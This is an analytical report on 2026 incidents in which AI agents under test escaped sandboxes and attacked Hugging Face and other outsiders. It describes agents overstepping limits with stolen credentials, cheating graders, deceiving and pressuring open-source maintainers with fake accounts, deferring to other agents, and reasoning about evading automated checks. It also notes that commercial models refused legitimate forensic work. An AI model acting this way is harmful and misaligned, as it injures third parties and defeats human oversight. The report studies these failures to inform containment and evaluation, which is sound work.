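The samples are too small to show what share of the agents had such doubts. They also came from a set that OpenAI assembled by looking for traces of the intrusion, so they don't represent everyone on the message board. But they show fairly clearly that agents that expressed ethical concerns rarely changed their behaviour much because of them.

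Training may have encouraged agents to give little weight to the costs to other people. The agent that copied the hidden software library first considered whether there was a "grading integrity issue", then concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." The reward it received may have reinforced both the cheating and the habit of dismissing doubts. OpenAI doesn't say whether it has tested this.

### The agents that held back

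A few agents did act on their concerns. One saw that another agent had uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, recognised this as an attack and decided to stay out of it. OpenAI quotes two more that refused after reading the message board. One of them called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

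Nobody has published a count of the refusals. Of the 533 agents already established on the board, at most about 50 stayed out of the attack, and some of those may have been busy with something else.

Other agents set themselves limits but continued the attack. One had a key that could restart or delete the machines running Hugging Face's services. It decided not to do either because of the "huge ethical risks", as Wijk and colleagues paraphrase its reasoning. But it kept investigating Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials.

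In one revealing case, an agent found that the machine the group had taken over at Modal held credentials for sending email. It considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for access, but worried that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea because the email would probably be unwanted and would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

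The agent that asked for permission said that 38148C had vetoed the email. An agent with that name had also found the working Hugging Face credentials and the first flaw in the company's servers. Names on the board usually belonged to one agent, so this was probably the same one. It seems to have objected to emailing a researcher, but not to breaking into the company that hosted the researcher's data.

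The agents didn't apply this line consistently, even to contact with people. They used stolen accounts to request access to private datasets, and one chose an account because it looked more established and so more likely to get approval. The dataset's owner would have been deciding based on a false identity, and deceiving someone this way is at least as manipulative as sending a polite email.

Models may have learned to recognise some kinds of wrongdoing better than others. "Social engineering" is a familiar label that might have triggered a refusal, while breaking into a server resembled the task OpenAI had given them. The agents' behaviour fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it.

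### Why no agent told a human

An agent that didn't want to take part could have stopped and told somebody at OpenAI or Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans to the hacking, the cheating or other unwanted behaviour. They found ten possible cases, of which three to six were genuine. That is fewer than one agent in 200, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

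An AI system that analysed these cases found three main reasons why agents didn't report security problems. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, including one that noticed exposed credentials and considered reporting them. Others saw no way to do it. One recognised "a massive real HF security breach" and asked, "We can notify? No user." A few posted on the message board instead, including one that found a private key in some logs and called on the other agents to contain the problem urgently.

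OpenAI is partly responsible for the second reason, since reporting is harder in a test with no user in the conversation and no obvious way to raise an alarm. The instructions can matter too. Zhang found that Fable reported broken tests only under the more detailed prompt.

But this isn't a full explanation. These agents had got onto the internet and into other people's accounts, and some had worked for days to get past obstacles to their task. They made no similar effort to find a way to report the attack, even when they wrote that they couldn't report it. They seem to have stopped at that obstacle because reporting the attack wasn't one of their goals.

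The agents also gave little thought to people when they considered detection, and thought mainly about the scorer and each other. The investigators found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated checks, but their reasoning about hiding from humans was rare and weak.

### Indifference, a weak norm or deference?

Complete indifference to harm doesn't fit the cases where one agent spared running machines, another vetoed an email, and a few refused to attack at all. If these agents had been indifferent, the kind and severity of harm should have made no difference to them. Indifference could still describe many of the agents that never mentioned a concern.

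The agents also showed concern for one another. They gave up chances of passing to help other agents, and one thought that keeping a newly discovered flaw to itself might be unfair to agents with their own tasks and deadlines. None of them seems to have considered fairness to Hugging Face's engineers, who also had deadlines. One possible reason is that the agents met only each other on the board, where they asked for help and thanked those who gave it. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents.

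More of the evidence can be explained by a weak norm against breaking into other people's systems. On this view, the models had learned that doing so is wrong, but an important goal easily outweighed the rule. This would explain why some agents described the attack as unethical and then carried on. It would also explain why OpenAI's product harness and instructions had a large effect, since a reminder can strengthen a norm that a model already has.

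The harness result has another possible explanation. An agent may stay within bounds because its operator tells it to, without giving any weight to the people it would otherwise harm. It would behave like an agent that cares about those people while the instructions are clear, but differently when they don't cover the situation, which is when concern for other people matters most.

Deference to other agents also played a part. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems when it paused and wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Then another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent dropped its objection and wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!", although the other agent had no authority over Hugging Face's systems.

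In the email veto, an agent also had a doubt and let another agent settle it, so the same deference could prevent harm or cause it.

An agent's own contribution can also seem small when many others are taking part. Suppose that 18 agents share the harm of 5 in the invented example equally, and that each counts only its own share, about 0.278. Even at *w* = 1, crossing is then worth slightly more than 0.02 to each agent, so they all cross and the full harm still happens. One of the agents in July reasoned that it should continue because its peers were already taking part, which at least resembles this mistake.

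Deference to other agents can't fully explain this, because some agent had to act first. OpenAI's account doesn't mention another agent telling the agent in May to use a stranger's Hugging Face token. The best reading of the evidence is that the models had a norm against harming outsiders, but it was too weak to stop most of them when they had a task to finish, and approval from other agents weakened it further.

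Researchers could test this reading by giving agents the same opportunity to break in while changing one factor at a time. If agents break in just as often when the harm to the victim is more serious, they are indifferent to that harm. If removing the other agents stops most of the break-ins, deference matters most. Because outsiders can't access the research model, they would have to run these experiments on Sol or newer models.

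OpenAI's planned changes cover all three possibilities. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* promises more training on actions that could harm third parties, in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The company is also making wider use of graders that check how an agent completed its task. These graders will reward agents for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is broken. Other training will teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

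The graders apply the penalty λD in practice, using a model's judgment instead of a formula. They can penalise an agent for a break-in during the run, before anyone at the victim organisation has noticed it. But they can only penalise what they recognise as harmful. If a grader, like the agents, objected to the email but not to the stolen password, it would pass the same failure on to the next model.

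## Who was harmed, who paid for the response, and what limited the damage?

The agents took little that belonged to Hugging Face's customers, but Hugging Face had to respond as if they had taken much more. The other victims include a security company, a business whose users' data Claude read, and the maintainers of an open-source project. Neither Hugging Face's first disclosure nor OpenAI's technical report gives the cost of the response, so the public knows the kinds of costs involved but not their size.

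### Hugging Face

The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to the summary of Hugging Face's timeline that Schneier reprinted. The datasets' names and files suggest that they held challenges and solutions from ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records the agents read were technical data about searches on the dataset server.

In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and had verified that its published software was clean. Tampering could have hurt the most people because developers download models and software from the platform and run them on their own machines, which could have spread the attack well beyond one company.

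Hugging Face's own losses were more serious. OpenAI reports that the agents copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production databases, private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system. They also took dozens of keys for other companies' services.

It's less clear who else may have seen the stolen material. The agents used public websites to transfer some of it. For example, one uploaded an encrypted copy of a private CyberGym archive to a public dataset, and a GPT-5.6 Sol agent put rows from a private dataset into a public one. A stranger could have copied those rows while they were online, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone did.

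Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution. It also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, before anyone knew that it came from a test at OpenAI.

Some of the work fell on Hugging Face's users, because the company recommended that they replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. This takes each person a few minutes, but the platform has many users.

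### The other outsiders

Less information is available about the smaller victims, and nearly all of it comes from the organisations whose agents caused the harm.

| Victim | Confirmed | Ruled out or not found | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal customer | Agents took over its container and attacked Hugging Face from there | A compromise of Modal's own platform | Whether the customer lost data or money |
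| User of Organization 1 | Agents stored tools and stolen credentials in the account from July 9 to 13 | Any effect on Organization 1 beyond this account | What the clean-up cost the user |
| Owners of the 15 systems that installed Claude's package | The systems ran malicious code | Ordinary developers among them, as far as Anthropic can tell | What checks the owners had to make |
| Security company that owned one of the 15 | Claude stole credentials and used them to enter its database | Deliberate targeting of the company | How much Claude read |
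| Company with the same name as the fictional target | Claude took credentials, reached several hundred rows of data and deleted a user account | Nothing reported | Whether the company told its users |
| Company that the research model entered | Claude downloaded files and installed a remote-control script | Nothing reported | What the files contained |
| Owner of the machine in the January case | Claude collected credentials, weakened settings and read one person's information | Nothing reported | How long the settings stayed weakened |
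| Open-source maintainers | An agent deceived and pressured them | Malicious code entering the project | How much time they lost |

Anthropic considers the case of the company with the same name its most serious. The phrase "several hundred rows" understates it, because Opus 4.7 had counted 433 users in the application, none of whom had any connection with AI testing, and had read chat histories.

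The 15 systems that ran Claude's package were in a better position, because they were probably meant to examine suspicious software. Anthropic believes one company lost credentials because its scanner treated packages from PyPI, the public registry, as safe to install. The owners of the other 14 systems still had to deal with unknown malware.

The agents got into the Organization 1 user's account with a login that was already public, so part of the fault may lie with whoever leaked it. But Hugging Face found the account in its own investigation before it knew OpenAI was involved, so for several days the account's owner could have looked like a suspect in a case that Hugging Face had already reported to the authorities.

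The table leaves out some people who are harder to count. Agents used leaked tokens belonging to Hugging Face users, including 14 from a single public dataset. They also sent requests to other services using exposed credentials they had found, and OpenAI does not name or count the owners. The software company JFrog had to reproduce and fix the flaws in its package store, and its customers then had to install the update. The fixes also had a benefit, since a criminal could have found the same flaws first.

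On July 27, Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations described in its July disclosure. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and three days later it was still trying to contact the third. The earliest incident was in April, so one victim may have gone about three months without knowing it had reason to change its passwords.

This also makes it hard to tell how complete the list of victims is. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but the two companies in Anthropic's case found out only because Anthropic searched its own records. If another developer doesn't search its records, companies its agents broke into may never find out.

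### Why response is expensive when little goes missing

Copying a password leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing afterward. Logs may show who read it, but an intruder with administrator rights can sometimes avoid or alter them. Responders therefore treat every credential the intruder could have reached as stolen, even without evidence that anyone took it.

Replacing a credential can also break the programs that use it. If several programs share a key, staff have to find them all and give each one the new key before cancelling the old one. The agents had reached dozens of keys and several Hugging Face clusters.

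On July 19, agents became administrators of OpenAI's own package store without repeating the earlier break-in, because they found a copy of the signing key that other agents had stolen six days before. OpenAI hadn't replaced the key because it didn't yet know about the theft.

Hugging Face's staff also had to go through the roughly 17,600 actions that the company recovered. Most had failed, but the staff still had to establish which ones. At one minute per action, this would take one person about 293 hours, or nearly 37 eight-hour working days. A failed attempt takes an agent almost no effort, so a swarm of agents can create a lot of work for a victim even when it achieves nothing. Fortune reported that Hugging Face listed "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" among the things that AI agents increase.

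Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. But its first attempt failed because the commercial models it tried refused the work. The analysis meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

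The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also meant that no stolen credentials left its systems. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models at the time. Depending on its terms, such a ban could have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2.

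OpenAI's agents had run without such filters, while the company they attacked had to work with them on. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but doesn't conclude that providers should drop their safeguards. Its advice is sensible for a company that already runs AI models, but harder for a small business to follow. Developers could instead give vetted defenders access to less restricted models, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. A victim would still need that access before the attack, since vetting could take longer than the intrusion.

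### What it cost the operators

OpenAI says the incident had no effect on its customers' data or the availability of its products. The incident did disrupt its research operation. The agents knocked out the package store on July 4, and OpenAI had to rebuild it. After the second break-in, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They began fully rebuilding the compromised cluster, along with its database and storage, and later removed the package store from the research environment.

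Losing the research model may have been more expensive. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. It moved the copies to restricted storage. OpenAI doesn't say what the model cost to train, but it was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's commercial models.

OpenAI also paid outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike. The only published cost is the roughly $400,000 of computing it provided for METR and Redwood Research's investigation.

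Anthropic and AISI lost time because both halted tests and had staff and AI systems search old records for similar cases. Delaying safety tests can also harm the public, because developers use the tests to decide what safeguards a new model needs.

But the operators chose to run these tests and expected to learn from them, unlike the companies their agents broke into. OpenAI worked with Hugging Face and JFrog after the incident, but its technical report mentions no compensation for either.

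### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit and commercial arms, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, on November 16, 2026. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

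California claims that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. It also claims that OpenAI is a public nuisance, which under state law means something that interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people.

OpenAI's report contains good evidence for the charge that the harm was foreseeable, above all the decision on June 27 to let a suspicious ExploitGym run continue. But California goes too far when it writes that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's report, the company's own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the exchange with Hugging Face the next day revealed that the alert was connected to the attack.

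The nuisance claim may be harder to prove, because Hugging Face is one company and not the general public. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Bonta argues OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure and institutions. *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI's agents broke into government agencies, schools and small businesses. These allegations could strengthen Bonta's argument, but a court has yet to test them.

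News reports disagree about how many incidents OpenAI disclosed. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 to the public. Focal News puts the disclosed number at 28. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, describes all of the 80 or so as undisclosed. By Xinhua's figures, most of the incidents, more than 50, were undisclosed.

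California wants court orders that force OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants could together owe up to $400,000, about the value of the computing that OpenAI gave the outside investigators. The sum could be much larger if the court counted every misleading statement or every customer who relied on one. Even so, the court orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

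California also asks for restitution, but only of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained. The time Hugging Face's staff spent on the response doesn't fit that description well, because OpenAI didn't gain those hours. The state could therefore win its case without Hugging Face recovering what it spent on the response.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. Anthropic's disclosures support the claim that other laboratories have identified the problem, but that has little bearing on whether OpenAI misled people about its own safety practices.

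### Other US investigations and the question of hacking charges

Several other states had acted before California sued. Fifteen states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In August, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, a legal order to provide information.

The states' announcements are not always accurate. Pennsylvania's says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but most of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI never released. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls the event a "massive" data breach. The intrusion was extensive, but five datasets and some search records do not amount to a massive loss of customer data.

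On August 3, Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet and led to a conviction under that law. But the worm's author designed it to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI meant its agents to stay in their sandbox. The law's main offences require a person to access a computer knowingly or intentionally. Prosecutors would have to show that somebody at OpenAI had this intent, which would be difficult on the published evidence.

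The same law lets victims sue and counts the cost of responding to a break-in as a loss, so it covers the kind of harm Hugging Face suffered. But the victim must first show that somebody violated the law, which raises the same problem of intent. A negligence claim against OpenAI would avoid that problem because it would depend on whether the company took reasonable care.

### The European Commission's inquiries

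The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had found the documents the companies provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

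*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could begin in December or January. Officially, the Commission has only sent its requests and is assessing the replies. It wants to know more about the breaches and whether any of the victims were in the EU. Breaking the rules can bring a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, which for a large developer would far exceed any penalty of $2,500 per violation.

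*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these cases. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The incidents happened during tests, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never meant for the market.

This has two possible answers. First, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Second, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could reply that it planned a laboratory test and that the agents reached the real world against its wishes. Its position is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if Sol was already on sale during the tests.

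If the exemption applies, the Act would regulate these models only once customers could use them. In the summer of 2026, agents harmed outsiders before that point, when the developers had switched off many of the safeguards.

The effect on the companies' reputations is harder to establish than their legal position. OpenAI has faced more scrutiny with each disclosure, including the further cases in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. KQED reported that Hugging Face shut the intrusion down by itself, days before OpenAI made the connection, which may have earned it some credit. In their public accounts, neither company says whether it lost customers.

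### What limited the damage

In three of these seven cases, outsiders' own controls stopped or limited the agents:

| Case | What stopped or limited the agents | Whose control it was |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Detection, limits on permissions and the final lock-out | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's cluster, July 19 | An alert, after which staff stopped the runs | OpenAI |
| Claude's malicious package | Automatic removal in under an hour | PyPI |
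| Research model at Anthropic | The model recognised a real company and stopped | None |
| Anthropic's January case | The agent used up its token budget | Anthropic, by accident |
| Open-source project | A maintainer rejected the code | The project |
| AISI's test as a whole | A security alert, after which staff ended the runs and isolated the machines | AISI |

PyPI's automatic system quickly removed a harmful package without information about who had published it or why, but 15 systems had already installed it. The human maintainer was slower, and an agent used fake accounts to press for approval, but the maintainer kept all of the malicious code out of the project. A single tired maintainer may not always manage to do that.

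AISI stopped its agents by ending the runs and isolating the machines, but the activity had already lasted three days. OpenAI also took hours to act on its July 19 alert.

At Hugging Face, the agents' narrow goal probably limited the damage as much as any control did. They held credentials for production databases and had administrator-level access to at least one cluster, but they were mainly looking for material that would help them pass a test. An agent with a key that could delete running machines chose not to use it. A criminal group with the same access could have demanded a ransom or sold the credentials. The small loss of customer data is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a similar intrusion would do if the intruder had a different goal.

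### What the operators changed

OpenAI has made the largest changes, partly because it had the most to fix. It no longer allows high-risk tests to reach the internet, either directly or through another system. Agents must run inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls. If an agent breaks through one layer, the other should still contain it. OpenAI also regularly uses its own models to attack its defences, to find flaws before agents in a test do.

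Under the new arrangement, high-risk tests can still use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages when their work requires it. In May, agents used an earlier controlled web service to act on Hugging Face with other people's tokens. A service that only supplies stored pages should be much harder to misuse that way, as long as agents can't make it send requests for them. Lower-risk research can use live pages, but only with OpenAI's case-by-case approval.

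OpenAI's new procedure will also set out which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. The company is building a tool that can halt every run of a given test across the company, and it plans to end runs automatically if nobody answers an alert. These changes address what happened on June 27 better than a stronger sandbox would, because the monitoring worked that day but staff let the agents continue.

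On the day California sued, OpenAI also announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release tests, Mills reported. The evaluators could be useful if they also see what happens during training and internal research, because the agents first misused the package store during training, and the model that led the attack was never going to be released.

Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in. It promised to monitor test records continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its contractors more strictly. It has since tightened its rules on internet access and on what prompts must tell the model. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did, which should reassure its customers. But it will keep running some tests without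 those safeguards, and during those tests outsiders depend on the test environment to contain the model.

AISI now monitors its agents' behaviour in real time and limits their internet access more tightly. In July, agents could create false identities and write to strangers without setting off an alarm.

Most of these measures are meant to contain agents or catch them sooner, and fewer help the people affected once an agent has got out. Early notice is probably the most useful thing an operator can give those people, because they can then cancel stolen credentials before anybody uses them again. OpenAI's new procedure assigns responsibility for notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but OpenAI's report gives no deadline. Anthropic began notifying the companies three days after it identified the incidents in July.

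## How far has the ability progressed, and how should the cases be read?

Before July 2026, the evidence that agents could attack a whole network came mostly from simulations in which nobody defended the network. OpenAI's agents then spent about two and a half days inside the systems of a company with its own security staff.

### What was new and what was routine

The attack was technically new in two ways. First, the agents found flaws in the package store that its maker didn't know about and used them to escape a sandbox. Second, hundreds of agents that OpenAI had started separately kept a single campaign going for days, leaving tools and results where others could pick them up.

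Much of the rest was routine. OpenAI's agents relied heavily on tokens and logins that people had left exposed on the internet. In Anthropic's cases, Claude got in through weak passwords, services without a login, an exposed debugging page and reused credentials. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar stresses that none of this required a zero-day. He argues that the controls that stop a human using these methods will also stop an agent.

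OpenAI concludes that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". This is generous, because the agents entered Hugging Face through a service that opens files uploaded by strangers, and such services are hard to secure. The flaws in the package store are better evidence of ability, because they were in another company's commercial product and OpenAI had just rebuilt and restricted its copy. OpenAI also concedes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

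In AISI's case, the agent used old tricks against people, and not very skilfully, but it was new that nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when a maintainer objected to the agent's code, Mythos 5 replied, "I don’t think your warning is fair". A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI thinks the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of its cases, because the outcome depended on people being careful.

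### Rates that can't be ranked

In its first review, Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Taken at face value, AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's.

| Tests | Runs with the behaviour | Rate | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first review | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% | Entering a real organisation's system |
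| AISI, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 8% | Any unsanctioned action against outsiders |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | Same |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | Same |
| AISI, the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | Same |
| OpenAI, ExploitGym in July | About 700 of tens of thousands | Roughly 1–4% | Taking part in the attack on Hugging Face, including preparation |

Much of the gap probably comes from how the organisations tested and what they counted. AISI gave every agent internet access, while Anthropic's total includes any run in which Claude might have had access. AISI also used a broader definition, which could include a fake account or a manipulative message to a stranger. Anthropic told its models they were offline, and AISI's prompts sometimes made the task look impossible. AISI could combine automated scanning with expert review of 122 runs, but Anthropic had to rely on an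 AI search that missed some transcripts.

Run length probably matters too. Anthropic's seven known break-in runs, including one it found later, each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In a large collection of shorter runs, agents would have less time in each run to go wrong.

The results for Mythos 5 depend heavily on the test. It accounts for one of the six runs in Anthropic's first review. Even if Anthropic had used Mythos 5 for only 1% of the 141,006 runs, its rate would be about 1 in 1,400. At AISI, it acted against outsiders in about one in five runs. In Anthropic's later simulation, where the task had no solution within bounds, it took severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

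AISI's comparison between models is fairer because they attempted the same exercise. If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally inclined to misbehave, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time. But this assumes the runs were independent, and some agents reused GitHub accounts left by earlier agents. The prompt error may also have affected one model more than the other.

The samples are also small. Sol had one case in 35 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 15%. The other five models had no cases, but they had only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in 20% of its runs would still have no cases in nine runs about 13% of the time, so their clean records aren't very reassuring.

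Anthropic's later search doesn't give a better rate. It found a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs, but that incident wasn't among the original 141,006. Dividing seven by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives about 1 in 69 million. That figure doesn't measure restraint, because only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed signs of internet access and many had nothing to do with security.

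Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate exactly what proportion of its agents joined the attack, because Wijk and colleagues report only that the company launched "tens of thousands" of them. The agents also shared stolen credentials and working exploits, so that proportion doesn't show how often an agent working alone would have attacked.

### Do later models cross boundaries less?

Anthropic's newest figures are encouraging. The company tested models in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The difference between the two newest models is too small to mean much, but the drop from Mythos 5 is large.

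Comparing later models with Mythos 5 makes the trend look steeper, though. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as an outlier that did unusually badly on tests of recklessness and biased reasoning, so almost any later model would look good beside it. Including earlier models would give a fairer picture of the trend.

There is some evidence that training caused part of the improvement. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in models going back to the Claude 4 series and found no single cause. The behaviour had generally become less common over time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates on a new test that Anthropic had kept out of training. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning also reduced it. These findings make it more plausible that the newer models really are different, although they also come from tests.

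The improvement isn't uniform. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a sandbox flaw to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

In the available comparison of OpenAI's models, by contrast, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than Sol or GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI reports a drop of more than a hundredfold in attacks on infrastructure, but that figure compares results from different harnesses and instructions, so it doesn't show whether newer models are more restrained.

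The closest result we have for Google's models is from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, where Gemini 3.1 Pro caused collateral damage less often than any other model tested. That test didn't measure how readily agents break out of a sandbox, so we can't use it to compare Google's models with Anthropic's in this respect.

AI models are still getting better at finding security flaws. In an Anthropic test, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for flaws in the Firefox browser.

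A fall from 39% to 3.1% is about a 13-fold reduction. Total harm would return to its earlier level if developers ran about 13 times as many agents in similar situations, or if each crossing did about 13 times as much damage. If both the number of agents and the damage per crossing increased fourfold, total harm would be somewhat higher than before.

### What suspicion of a test does to the figures

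A model may behave better in a test because it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 expresses this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Suppose that a model never crosses the boundary when it suspects a test. If *s* is the share of scenarios in which it is suspicious and *r* is its rate of crossing when it isn't, then:

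observed rate = (1 − *s*) × *r*

For an observed rate of 3.1%, this gives:

| Share of scenarios with suspicion (*s*) | Rate when the model isn't suspicious (*r*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 92% | 39% |

The 43% comes from a different set of tests. Anthropic had an investigator examine transcripts using tools for reading a model's internal activity, and had another model judge whether awareness of being tested had shaped an actual choice. According to cheema's 2026 LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the judge found that it had done so in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, 36% of Opus 5.5's, 35% of Mythos 5.1's and 32% of Opus 5's.

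If suspicion was about as common in the weakened sandbox, it would explain only a small part of the fall from 39%, but if it was present in more than 90% of scenarios, it could explain nearly all of the fall. An obviously weak sandbox might make a model more suspicious than an ordinary conversation does.

Suspicion could also have the opposite effect. In Anthropic's simulation of its incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that nothing was real. A model that reasons this way might cross boundaries more often in tests than on systems it recognises as real, in which case 3.1% would be too high. As cheema complains, Anthropic reports how often awareness of being tested shapes a choice, but not whether it makes the choice better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic could help answer this by publishing separate results for scenarios with and without signs of suspicion.

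Later models could also learn to recognise the scenario of Mythos 5's package attack, because Anthropic has made the transcript public, and this may make tests based on it less reliable. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the new models' system card, lists impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and publishing harmful packages in its contents, all sensible things to test after the events of the summer. Anthropic expects that its tests still have gaps like the one that let Mythos 5's behaviour go unnoticed. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low.

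### Publicity

After AISI's disclosure, Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reported that some commentators wondered whether the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were a stunt to advertise powerful models. The SANS Internet Storm Center had made a milder version of this point in July, when it noted that disclosures like OpenAI's also serve as marketing. It advised readers to treat the claims as marketing until someone independent had corroborated them.

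That has since happened for the main facts. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before anyone had connected it to OpenAI, and its records support the later accounts. METR took no payment for its investigation. AISI is a government body with no model to sell, and it disclosed an embarrassing failure of its own. California has also sued OpenAI over the incident, which makes a publicity motive less likely.

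However, the companies choose how to describe real events. OpenAI describes targets as "hardened", which makes its agents sound more formidable, and Anthropic cites its incidents in support of slowing frontier AI development, a policy it already favoured. Readers have good reason to trust the sequence of events more than the companies' characterisation of it.

### Operational error

In July, Anthropic judged its own cases to be closer to operational failure than to misalignment. It considered Claude's mistake about where it was "arguably" reasonable, and the newest model had stopped when it realised its mistake.

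Anthropic has now abandoned much of this reading. Mythos 5 wrote several times during its run that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, so its belief that nothing was real seems to have affected its plan less than Anthropic first thought. The replays also suggest that the newest model stopped mostly by luck.

The incidents still depended on operational mistakes. All four took place in environments built by the same contractor, and Anthropic believes none would have occurred if those environments had been offline. Opus 4.7 also went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised it. But an operator's mistake that makes an attack possible doesn't necessarily explain how a model responds to the opportunity.

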